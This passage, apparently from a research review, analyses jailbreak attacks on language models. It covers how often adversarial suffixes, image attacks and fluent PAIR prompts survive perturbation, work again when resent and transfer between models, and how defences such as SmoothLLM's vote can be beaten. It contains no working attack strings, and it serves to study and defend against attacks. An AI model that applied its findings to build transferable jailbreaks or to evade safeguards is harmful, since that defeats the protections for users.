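In the *FORCE* results, much of the ordinary image attack's apparent transfer to LLaVA-1.6 may have been the model's normal compliance. Lin and colleagues report a 35% success rate for that attack on AdvBench requests, with up to 100 images per request. Cui and colleagues found that the model complied with 21% of the same requests without any attack.

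Cui and colleagues' full attack either barely raised the success rate or lowered it on the strongest models they tested. Success on GPT-5 was 24% without the attack and 26% with it, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. They attribute this to the difference in size between these models and the source model, but the models also differ in safety training and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

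### More transfer in 2026

Image jailbreaks now transfer much better between some open models. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built images on an open model with 8 billion parameters and tried them on two others. The images succeeded 70% and 79% of the time, compared with about 5% for plain text requests. Their attack used information about how the targets had responded to earlier attacks, so these figures overstate what an attacker could do with the source model alone. The *FORCE* attack, which doesn't use such information, reached 66% and 75% in the same test.

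In Lin and colleagues' own experiments a year earlier, *FORCE* had succeeded only 2% and 11% of the time on two early-fusion models, even with up to 100 images per request. The source models, targets and requests all differed, so the rise has no single clear cause. But greater robustness is an unlikely explanation, because both papers used the same attack. Gupta and colleagues mention research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If that is true of how models represent images, image jailbreaks could transfer more often without becoming more robust.

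Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that working images are not always isolated from each other. Only 12 of 21 evenly spaced blends between two working images worked on the source model, but all 21 images along a curved path between the same two did. They note that not every image in such a connected region transfers. Such a path can be narrow, so an image on it may fail after a small change in another direction, even if many of its neighbours along the path work.

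## How often jailbreaks survive small changes and repeated sampling

Jailbreaks found by automated search tend to be fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed characters in adversarial suffixes built on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Unaltered, the suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters reportedly cut the success rate below 1% for some kinds of change. The paper is inconsistent about which kinds. Its main text gives this figure for inserting characters and for overwriting one unbroken stretch, but its graph caption gives it for replacing scattered characters.

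### A vote among altered copies

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built on this fragility, works in four steps:

1. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. It alters the whole prompt, because it can't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A separate check decides which of the responses count as jailbreaks.
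4. If more than half of them do, the defence returns one of the harmful responses. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, which rests on an assumption about the suffix. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k*-unstable if it stops working exactly when at least *k* of its characters have changed. The probability $\alpha$ that an altered copy is harmless is then the probability that at least *k* of the random changes land in the suffix. With *N* copies, the defence blocks the attack with probability

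$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 20 characters, ending in a 10-character suffix, and the defence makes five copies, changes 4 characters in each, and takes a majority vote. If two changes are enough to break the suffix, each copy is harmless 71% of the time, and the vote blocks the attack 85% of the time. If breaking the suffix takes three changes, each copy is harmless only 29% of the time, and the vote blocks the attack 15% of the time. Voting helps the defender only against attacks that fail in most of the altered copies.

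The defence also alters harmless prompts, which limits how many characters it can change without making the model less accurate. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Another result from Robey and colleagues casts doubt on the figure of less than 1%. With two altered copies, the defence fails only if both responses are harmful, so it can't fail more often than it would with one. With 10% of characters changed, the two-copy version still failed on Vicuna 14% to 40% of the time, depending on the kind of change. Jailbreaks must have worked on single altered copies at least that often, unless altering the request along with the suffix helped the attack.

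The judge may be part of the explanation. Robey and colleagues found that models often responded to heavily altered prompts by noting that they contained unrelated words and symbols, and that several judges classify such replies as jailbreaks. Adding copies of the prompt brought the measured success rate below 1% on both models, and an adaptive attack did no better than an ordinary one. The suffixes are clearly fragile, though it is hard to say exactly how fragile.

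### Which attacks meet the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) write in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the strict assumption "rarely holds in practice", even for suffixes found by search. They varied how many characters they changed in suffixes for Llama 2 and found that success declined gradually and didn't reach zero. The table gives values from the curves they fitted to their results.

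| Characters changed | Scattered through the suffix | In one unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 21% |
| 6 | 4% | 13% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% |

The fits are rough, since both columns should start from the same value but don't. Still, scattered changes did much more damage than the same number of changes in one place, and Robey and colleagues' two-copy test shows the same difference. This is probably because changing ten scattered characters can spoil ten tokens, while changing ten neighbouring characters spoils only a few.

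Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore propose a looser assumption, that a jailbreak works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least *k* characters of its suffix have changed. The probability that a copy is harmless is then at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the probability that *k* or more characters change. This assumption is more realistic, but they estimate $\varepsilon$ from the average success of many suffixes, which can hide the suffixes that survive changes most often.

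For example, suppose 100 suffixes work in 5% of altered copies on average. If each suffix works in 5% of its copies, an attack gets past a five-copy vote about 0.1% of the time. If five suffixes work in every copy and the other 95 never work, the average is still 5%, but those five get past the vote every time. A guarantee about a particular suffix therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ for that suffix.

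Jailbreaks in fluent language fit the assumption less well. They may have no separate suffix to break, and a model can usually still read a sentence with a few typos. Robey and colleagues tested prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes ordinary-looking text. SmoothLLM only halved their success on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found that stopping PAIR prompts took more character changes than stopping suffixes found by search. Robustness to perturbation therefore depends on both the model and the style of the jailbreak.

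### Sending the same jailbreak again

A jailbreak can also fail when the same prompt is sent again. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time when resent, image prompts 25%, and audio prompts 15%. The average for text ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These figures are for a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. At temperature 0, most of the prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. The replies still varied a little, because commercial models aren't fully predictable even at this setting. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature 0, the replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

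*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* seems only partly right to conclude that its successes exploit "system randomness" and not a reliable pattern. If every prompt had the same 1% chance of working, prompts that had worked once would work again 1% of the time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain requests succeeded 0.6% of the time, while jailbreaks that had worked once succeeded again 46% of the time. Those jailbreaks must have been much more likely to work than plain requests. Much of the randomness may therefore be in which prompts work, and less in whether a given prompt works again. The all-or-nothing results at temperature 0 also support this.

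Refusals look much more stable when the test includes all kinds of prompts, not just those that have worked once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the overall verdict from five responses to the same prompt. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are slightly inflated because each single response was also one of the five. Jailbreaks could also be very unstable despite the high average, since a model may consistently refuse or answer most prompts and vary only on the few near the boundary between refusing and answering.

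An inconsistent judge can make a jailbreak look unreliable. In Monteuuis and colleagues' test, requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten lowered success rates only because the judge's verdicts were partly random. If the target model had written a new response for each verdict, its own randomness should have caused some drop even with a perfectly consistent judge. The test therefore seems to measure the judge's consistency and gives little evidence about the jailbreak's reliability. For one attack, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the success rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%.

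### Easy requests can look like transfer

Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others on almost any model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* ranked requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. Correlations with a model hardened by a defence called circuit breaking were only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that circuit breaking protects against a different set of requests.

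When the same requests are easy or hard on both models, jailbreaks can appear to transfer, and robustness can seem to predict transfer. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 jailbreaks for easy requests and 1,000 for hard ones. Each jailbreak works 80% of the time if the request is easy and 10% if it is hard, whether it is tried on the source model, on the source model after a small change to the prompt, or on the target model. Within each group, the outcomes of the trials are independent.

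| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Share that work on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the source | 800 | 100 | 72% |
| Still worked after the change | 640 | 10 | 79% |
| Stopped working after the change | 160 | 90 | 55% |

Across all 2,000 jailbreaks, the success rate on the target is only 45%. Success on the source therefore seems to predict success on the target, and surviving the change seems to predict it even better, but only because the successful jailbreaks are mostly for easy requests. To control for how easy the request is, a researcher has to compare robust and fragile jailbreaks for the same request.

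In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same kind of safety training and collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. To measure how much the models agreed, they correlated the rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

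In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 91 jailbreak templates surrounds one of 300 harmful requests. This let Chang and colleagues estimate each template's strength and each request's difficulty, and subtract both. The last column shows how well the models agreed on what was left.

| What the two models share | Correlation, all jailbreak prompts | Correlation with template and request effects removed |
|---|---|---|
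| The same pretraining run, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 | about 0.95 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 0.421 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 0.365 |

Much of the agreement between separately trained models came from strong templates and easy requests. A strong template that works on both models is real transfer, and jailbreak strength is already known to predict transfer. Easy requests aren't evidence of transfer, because they succeed on both models whichever jailbreak the attacker uses. Chang and colleagues subtracted both effects together, so the lower correlations that resulted understate how well the jailbreaks transfer.

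In the same study, jailbreaks that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten were often equally reliable on other models. This was true 75% of the time for another model from the same pretraining run, 61% for a model from a separate run with the same data, and 59% for a model trained on different data. Without the same figures for less reliable prompts, we can't tell whether reliability improves transfer.

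The models had only about a billion parameters each, and the automated judge missed many refusals. The average success rate was 53% by the judge's labels, but an audit suggested 28%. Human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run agreed more closely than models from separate runs, so the judge's errors don't explain that difference.

### Changing the instructions around the jailbreak

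SmoothLLM alters the attacker's text. In everyday use, the text around it can change too, because companies give chatbots a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the jailbreaks fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tested three published attacks on seven small open models, first with the default setting and then with five system prompts that gave the model different personalities. Plain harmful requests never succeeded in any of these six settings.

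The success rate of one attack on Llama 2 rose from 2% to 58% when the model was given a conscientious personality. In another comparison, the success rate of an attack on Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2%. Park and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so ordinary sampling noise doesn't explain these shifts. They are the largest among many comparisons, but the first is a change from 1 success to 29 on a test set of 50 requests.

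The destruction rate counts only the attacks that stop working, so in the first case it would miss the 28 or more that began to work. The second case implies a destruction rate of at least 96% for a change that had nothing to do with safety.

No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. On Llama 2, the conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate by 56 percentage points, the second's by 4, and the third's not at all. An attack can also succeed often under the default setting without being robust. The same attack worked on 90% of requests for Llama 3.1 and 96% for Vicuna under that setting, but across the five personalities its success rate ranged from 38% to 86% on Llama 3.1 and only from 94% to 98% on Vicuna.

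Ordinary roles had similar effects. On a larger version of Llama 2, where the default success rate was 14%, asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. Park and colleagues also reworded each personality prompt ten times. On average, the personalities kept the same order from most to least vulnerable, which suggests that the meaning of the instructions matters. The exact wording also mattered, since the original prompt for an agreeable personality gave a success rate of 6%, while its rewordings averaged 18%.

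All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so these shifts may be larger or smaller in current models. The results do show that a jailbreak needs separate tests for robustness to typing errors and robustness to a new system prompt.

### Telling robustness from reliability

Perturbation robustness and reliability are easy to confuse because a lack of either can make a jailbreak that worked before fail. The table below uses three invented jailbreaks. Its third column shows the destruction rate a researcher would find by altering jailbreaks that had worked once and sending each altered version once.

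| Success rate unaltered | Success rate after a small change | Measured destruction rate | Chance of beating a five-copy vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 99% |

The jailbreak in the second row is just as robust as the one in the third, and it looks fragile only because it is unreliable. Running the original and altered prompts repeatedly would show this, if the judge is consistent.

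SmoothLLM's vote doesn't separate robustness from reliability either, because a jailbreak must both survive the changes and work in most of the samples to get past it consistently. Attacks that beat this kind of defence will therefore tend to be both more robust and more reliable than other attacks. If they also transfer better, the reason could be reliability rather than robustness.

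## Which jailbreaks carry over from one language model to another

Researchers disagree about how often jailbreaks transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built jailbreak suffixes on open models and found that they also worked on some commercial chatbots, and many people concluded that such suffixes transfer widely. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested transfer on 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent.

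They built three suffixes on each of the three sets of source models that had done best in 2023. These models were all versions of the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. They added every suffix to the same 25 harmful requests and had a safety classifier judge the replies. They then subtracted the success rate of the same requests without the suffix, to avoid crediting a suffix with replies that a model would have given anyway.

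Suffixes from some of the sets worked on MPT-7B, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, but the average gain was close to zero for all three sets on the six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Two other attack methods, including one that produces fluent text instead of nonsense, also transferred inconsistently.

Meade and colleagues could still reproduce part of the 2023 result. They repeated the original procedure, including its scoring, which checks for stock refusal phrases and reports the best of three suffixes. They got similar success rates on the models that both studies tested. But three of the five models in the reproduction had also served as sources, so only the other two, MPT-7B and Llama 2, were tests of transfer. The suffixes worked on MPT-7B but failed on Llama 2, which the earlier study hadn't included as a target. Meade and colleagues also found transfer to GPT-3.5, but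 little to GPT-4.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Meade and colleagues call transfer inconsistent if suffixes from one set of sources fail on most other models, but a suffix that fails on most models can still break a widely used chatbot. They claim only that the usual search doesn't reliably find suffixes that break the resistant models, not that no such suffixes exist.

### How the target learned to refuse

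Meade and colleagues link the difference between targets to their safety training. The six resistant models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The other seven had not, though some had learned to refuse through fine-tuning, by imitating example answers written by others.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without making it resistant to jailbreak suffixes. Meade and colleagues trained one model on answers from Llama 2, and it refused plain harmful requests almost as consistently as the resistant models did. But a short search found suffixes that raised its rate of harmful replies by at least 40 percentage points, while a search of the same length on Llama 2 had no effect.

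This doesn't show that preference optimisation causes the resistance, because the models also differ in size, training data and how hard their developers had looked for weaknesses. In one comparison without these differences, Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by fine-tuning and the other by preference optimisation. Suffixes broke both about equally easily. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimisation to work well. That may be right, but they still have no controlled test that supports preference optimisation as the cause.

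Resistant models were also poor sources of transferable attacks. Suffixes built on Llama 2, Gemma or Starling didn't transfer consistently, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But there were hardly any successful attacks to transfer. Suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an attack that does beat a resistant model would transfer, and they don't necessarily contradict the image experiments, where attacks built on slightly hardened models transferred better.

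### Strength on the source and similarity between models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked which jailbreaks transfer, and between which models. They applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sent every prompt ten times to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for a total of about two million replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer to the harmful request).

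From these scores $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$ they calculated two figures for each prompt and model:

$$\text{strength}=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max_j s_j .$$

A prompt that gets one perfect answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The two figures often differ a lot. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Strength in this sense mostly measures how reliably a jailbreak works, and partly how useful the replies are. Angell and colleagues sent identical prompts each time, so strength doesn't measure robustness to perturbation.

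They measured how similar two models are without using any harmful text. They fed 10,000 ordinary prompts to each model and recorded its internal representation of each one. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbour links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

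$$\text{similarity}=\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}.$$

If two models have 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours in common, their two lists for that prompt contain 150 different neighbours in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it can compare models whose representations have different sizes or orientations. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

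The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source is useless as a guide, and 1 means that it is a perfect one. Angell and colleagues calculated the AUROC for all 380 combinations of source and target, then averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

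A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model, and the prediction was better when the models were more similar. No very similar pair had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues' study is large and careful, but a high AUROC doesn't mean that many jailbreaks transfer. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 jailbreaks work on the source model, and only the two strongest of them work on the target. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, even though only 1% of the successful jailbreaks transfer. This is one reason the results don't contradict Meade and colleagues' finding that suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. Another is that Angell and colleagues mostly used readable strategies, applied in the same way to every model, while Meade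 and colleagues used suffixes tuned to particular source models.

The standard for success on the target model is also lenient. A prompt succeeds if any of its ten replies scores at least 0.5, so a prompt that gets such a reply 10% of the time would succeed in about 65% of tests. Some requests are easy to jailbreak on almost any model, so part of the AUROC reflects the requests rather than the jailbreaks.

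### Making the source model more like the target

Similar models often come from the same developer or have similar training data and safety training, any of which could make the same jailbreaks work on both. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues changed it in three pairs of models from different families by training the source to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. They never used the target's answers to harmful ones.

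Similarity rose in all three pairs. In one pair it went from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours instead of 44. Prompts that were strong on the source were more successful on the target than before. Newly built suffixes also transferred better from the retrained sources than from the original ones.

This is better evidence of cause than the correlation across 380 combinations. For existing prompts, however, retraining the source changed only which prompts were strong on it. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so each prompt worked exactly as well on the target as before. A prompt's strength on the retrained source was a better predictor of its strength on the target.

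The natural explanation is that training made the source more similar to the target. Another possibility is that training made the source harder to jailbreak, so that only the most powerful prompts still counted as strong, and those would do better on almost any target. Testing the same selected prompts on models that the source had not imitated would help distinguish the two explanations.

The new suffixes avoid part of this problem because the attack changed. They may have transferred better because the source model had become more similar to the target, or because it produced stronger suffixes in general. Either way, the experiment raised transfer by changing the source model, and nobody measured whether the new suffixes were more robust to changes in their text.

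### Models that differ only by chance

Chang and colleagues found that two models trained on the same text by the same method can still be vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks. Their 150 models came from 25 collections of text. For each collection, they took three models from separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy.

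Repeating pretraining on the same text lowered the correlation between two models' success rates from 0.984 to 0.811. Changing the text as well lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779. This pattern held for all 25 collections.

Separate training runs normally start with different random parameters and read the text in a different order. To check whether these differences explain the result, Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with the same starting parameters and text order. The correlation between models from the original run and its repeats was only 0.844, a little above the 0.814 for ordinary separate runs on that text. Large training runs can't be repeated exactly, because tiny differences in how the processors do the arithmetic build up. So a developer that repeated its own training run would probably get a model with noticeably different weaknesses.

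The differences are distinctive enough to identify which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and matched it to the candidate with the most similar pattern of successes. This match was its sibling from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

These results are for models with the same safety training. When Chang and colleagues kept the pretraining run but changed the safety examples, the correlation fell to 0.558. When both differed, it was 0.470. Changing the safety examples therefore mattered more than changing the run, which fits Meade and colleagues' view that safety training has a large influence on transfer. Models from two companies normally differ in both, so 0.470 is probably a better guide to them than 0.811, although the models that gave 0.470 still shared a design and much of their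 other training.

How much agreement fell depended on the kind of jailbreak. When the pretraining run stayed the same and the safety examples changed, the correlation was 0.821 for jailbreaks that people had written around a harmful request, but 0.390 for prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. The original safety examples included training prompts from that collection, so removing them may have changed how the models handled such prompts in particular.

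### Which attack works best

When researchers compare attacks to find the most dangerous one, they usually test them on one copy of a model. Chang and colleagues tested 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, and in 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text.

The top template can change between models just because several are nearly tied, so Chang and colleagues also checked how often larger leads were reversed. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed 2.2% of the time on a sibling from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from a separate run. Even leads of more than 20 points were reversed 8.9% of the time.

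A convincing test of whether robustness improves transfer therefore needs several targets, and trying many prompts on one target can't replace them. Suppose a robust attack does 15 points better than an ordinary one on a single target. If the two attacks behave like these templates, the result could easily have gone the other way on a target that differs only by chance differences in training. Some of the reversals reflect small samples, since each template had between 5 and 24 prompts, but small samples affected the siblings just as much.

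### Base rates for reliable jailbreaks

Prompts that were reliably effective on one of Chang and colleagues' models, meaning that they worked at least nine times in ten, were reliably effective on another 59% to 75% of the time. These figures mean little without a base rate. If 60% of all prompts were reliably effective on a typical model, a carry-over rate of 60% would show no connection between the models at all. The base rate follows from another figure that Chang and colleagues report, the share of prompts that are reliably effective on both models. Write $b$ for the base rate, $c$ for the share effective on both, and $r$ for the carry-over rate. Then

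$$b=\frac cr=\frac{16.2\%}{75.0\%}\approx 21.6\% .$$

The result is practically the same for the other two kinds of pair. The carry-over rate for prompts that are *not* reliably effective on the first model is then $(b-c)/(1-b)$.

| What the two models share | Reliable on the first model: share reliable on the second | Not reliable on the first model: share reliable on the second |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 75.0% | 7% |
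| The same text, but separate runs | 60.9% | 11% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 11% |

A jailbreak that is reliable on one model is therefore at least five times as likely as other prompts to be reliable on another, even when the models were trained on different text. This supports Angell and colleagues' finding with a different set of models and a different measure. However, this is a correlation that either strong templates or easy requests would produce. The judge also missed many refusals, so the true base rate is probably lower than 21.6%.

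The strict threshold makes transfer look worse than it was. A prompt that works 95% of the time on one model and 85% on another counts as failing to transfer, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Complete reversals were rare. A prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other in only about 0.2% of comparisons between separate runs on the same text.

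Chang and colleagues also selected the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model. Compared with how often they worked on that model, these prompts worked 93% as often on a model from a separate training run on the same text, and 92% as often on a model trained on different text.

Only about 0.4% of the prompts were reliably effective on all 150 models. A reliable jailbreak will probably work well on another similar model, but if an attacker tries it on enough models, it will almost certainly be unreliable on at least one.

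Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between siblings and separate runs at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters. The gap showed no sign of disappearing with size, but these models are all far smaller than current commercial ones.

### What a suffix does inside the model

Strength describes how well a jailbreak works without explaining why. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the explanation in the model's refusal direction. To find this direction, researchers average a model's internal activity over many harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. If $a$ is the activity after a plain request, $a'$ the activity after the same request with a suffix, and $v$ the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

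$$\text{push}=a\cdot v-a'\cdot v .$$

A large positive push means that the suffix makes the request look much less like something the model would refuse.

For each of four open models, Ball and colleagues made 100 suffixes per request for 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Most of their evidence is about universality, meaning success on new requests to the same model, and a smaller part is about transfer between models.

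A larger push predicted more success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was built for multiplied the odds by only 1.06 to 1.9, and similarity explained at most 5% of the variation in success. Suffixes seem to act on refusal in general, and hardly at all through the wording or subject of a particular request.

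These numbers make push look more useful as a predictor than it is, because Ball and colleagues measured it on the same combination of request and suffix whose success they were predicting. If a suffix has already moved the model away from refusing a request, it isn't surprising that the model answers. Push may be better seen as a step toward success than as a property of the suffix that could be known beforehand.

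The researchers also tested causation more directly by changing the search so that it rewarded push as well. They tried six levels of reward. At the best level, the share of successful combinations on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but at the highest levels it fell to about 1%. The gain is small in absolute terms, and picking the best of six levels slightly exaggerates it, but it suggests that push contributes to success up to a point.

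The evidence on transfer between models covers only Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. For suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 4. In the other direction, Ball and colleagues found no significant effects, probably because too few suffixes worked to reveal a pattern.

They describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two models, so by their description the suffixes built on the more resistant model transferred better. This resembles the image experiments, where using a slightly hardened source model improved transfer. But Qwen was also much easier to break with its own suffixes, and an easy target would produce the same asymmetry even if the two sources were equally good. To compare the sources, researchers would have to test both sets of suffixes on the same third model.

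Push could cause both robustness and transfer. A suffix that pushes a model far past the point of refusal might still work after a few changed characters weaken it, and might also work on a model that responds to it less. Robust suffixes would then tend to transfer, but making a suffix more robust without increasing its push might not improve transfer. This is a guess, because Ball and colleagues didn't measure whether suffixes with more push survive more changes.

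### Plain language and nonsense suffixes

The evidence that seems to support the hypothesis most strongly comes from comparing different kinds of jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compared PAIR's plain-language jailbreaks with suffixes found by search, on both transfer between models and success against SmoothLLM.

Robey reports that the plain-language jailbreaks often transferred better. They also survived changes to their characters better in the earlier tests of SmoothLLM. The more robust kind of jailbreak therefore also transfers more, as the correlation claim predicts.

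But this comparison covers only two kinds of attack, and they differ in much besides robustness. Robey attributes the better transfer largely to the fact that people can read and understand the prompts. That is plausible, since models from different companies all learn what ordinary sentences mean, while their reactions to nonsense strings may depend on quirks of each model. Readable text also tolerates typing errors, so readability could produce both robustness and transfer without either affecting the other.

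The attacks also differed in how often they worked on the source model. On Vicuna, PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of requests and the suffix search for 56%. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded on 4% and the suffix search on 2%. Robey used 100 requests, so the Llama 2 results are only four jailbreaks and two, far too few for a meaningful transfer rate.

Robey counted transfer only among jailbreaks that had worked on the source model, which removes some but not all of this difference. One jailbreak may work on the source nearly every time and another only occasionally, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that the more reliable one will transfer better. The choice of requests probably has the opposite effect. If the suffix search succeeded mainly on easier requests, its jailbreaks should have transferred more easily, so plain language may have a larger advantage than the comparison shows.

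Fluent text doesn't guarantee transfer either. On models trained by preference optimisation, the fluent attack that Meade and colleagues tested did as badly as suffixes. The target's resistance can matter more than the kind of jailbreak. PAIR built new prompts for each model, so it didn't rely on transfer. It succeeded on 73% of requests to Gemini Pro and about half of those to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on only 3% and 0% of those to two versions of Claude.

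### How robustness can seem to matter when it doesn't

Mixing plain-language jailbreaks with suffixes can mislead a researcher in the same way as mixing easy and hard requests. Suppose 50 plain-language prompts and 50 suffixes all work on the source model. After a small change to the text, 40 of the plain prompts and 10 of the suffixes still work. Suppose also that 60% of plain prompts and 10% of suffixes transfer to another model, whether or not they survived the change. When the two kinds are pooled, 50% of the jailbreaks that survived transfer, compared with 20% of those that didn't, even though survival makes no difference to transfer within either kind.

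| | Survived the change | Of these, transferred | Did not survive | Of these, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language prompts | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Suffixes | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All jailbreaks | 50 | 25 (50%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |

In the bottom row, robust jailbreaks transfer two and a half times as often as fragile ones, but only because most of the robust ones are plain-language prompts, which transfer more often. Within each kind of prompt, robust and fragile jailbreaks transfer equally often.

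In this example, making a suffix more robust leaves its chance of transferring at 10%, though the bottom row alone might suggest a rise from 20% to 50%. The bottom row is still useful for prediction, because someone who knows only that a jailbreak survived a change would be right to expect better transfer. It supports the claim that robustness and transfer are correlated, but doesn't show whether making a jailbreak more robust improves its transfer.

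Splitting the jailbreaks by kind removes this confusion. If robustness did help, jailbreaks that survived perturbation would transfer more often than those of the same kind that failed. For example, 26 of the 40 surviving plain prompts might transfer (65%), against 4 of the 10 that failed (40%), which gives the same 60% rate for plain prompts overall. Even then, the survivors might be stronger or come from easier requests, so a fair comparison would use jailbreaks of the same kind, for the same request and with the same success rate on the unchanged source model.

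The published measurements don't allow that comparison yet. Angell and colleagues and Chang and colleagues sampled each prompt many times on many models, as a control for reliability requires, but they did not measure destruction rates. Meade and colleagues say they did not study how defences affect transfer. Robey's comparison includes both other target models and a defence that changes the text, but it compares whole attack methods, so it can't show whether the individual jailbreaks that survive the defence are also the ones that transfer.

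## Whether defences that reward robust attacks make them spread

A company that defends its own model could leave the world's models less safe overall, but only if four things happen in turn:

1. The defence blocks fragile attacks and lets robust ones through.
2. Attackers respond by building robust attacks that they would not otherwise have built.
3. Those attacks work on other models more often than ordinary attacks do.
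4. The extra harm on other models is greater than the harm the defence prevents.

The whole chain can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each step had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, there would be a 24% chance that all four hold. Researchers have so far tested the steps separately, usually with different models and attacks.

### What a perturbation defence lets through

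SmoothLLM, which takes a vote among a model's responses to randomly altered copies of a prompt, stops most adversarial suffixes but fewer fluent jailbreaks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found the same pattern in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* when they tested a similar defence on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests tried three times each.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with the defence |
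|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7% | 3% |
| One fixed suffix added to every request | 32% | 5% |
| Fluent prompts, built separately for each setting | 74% | 65% |

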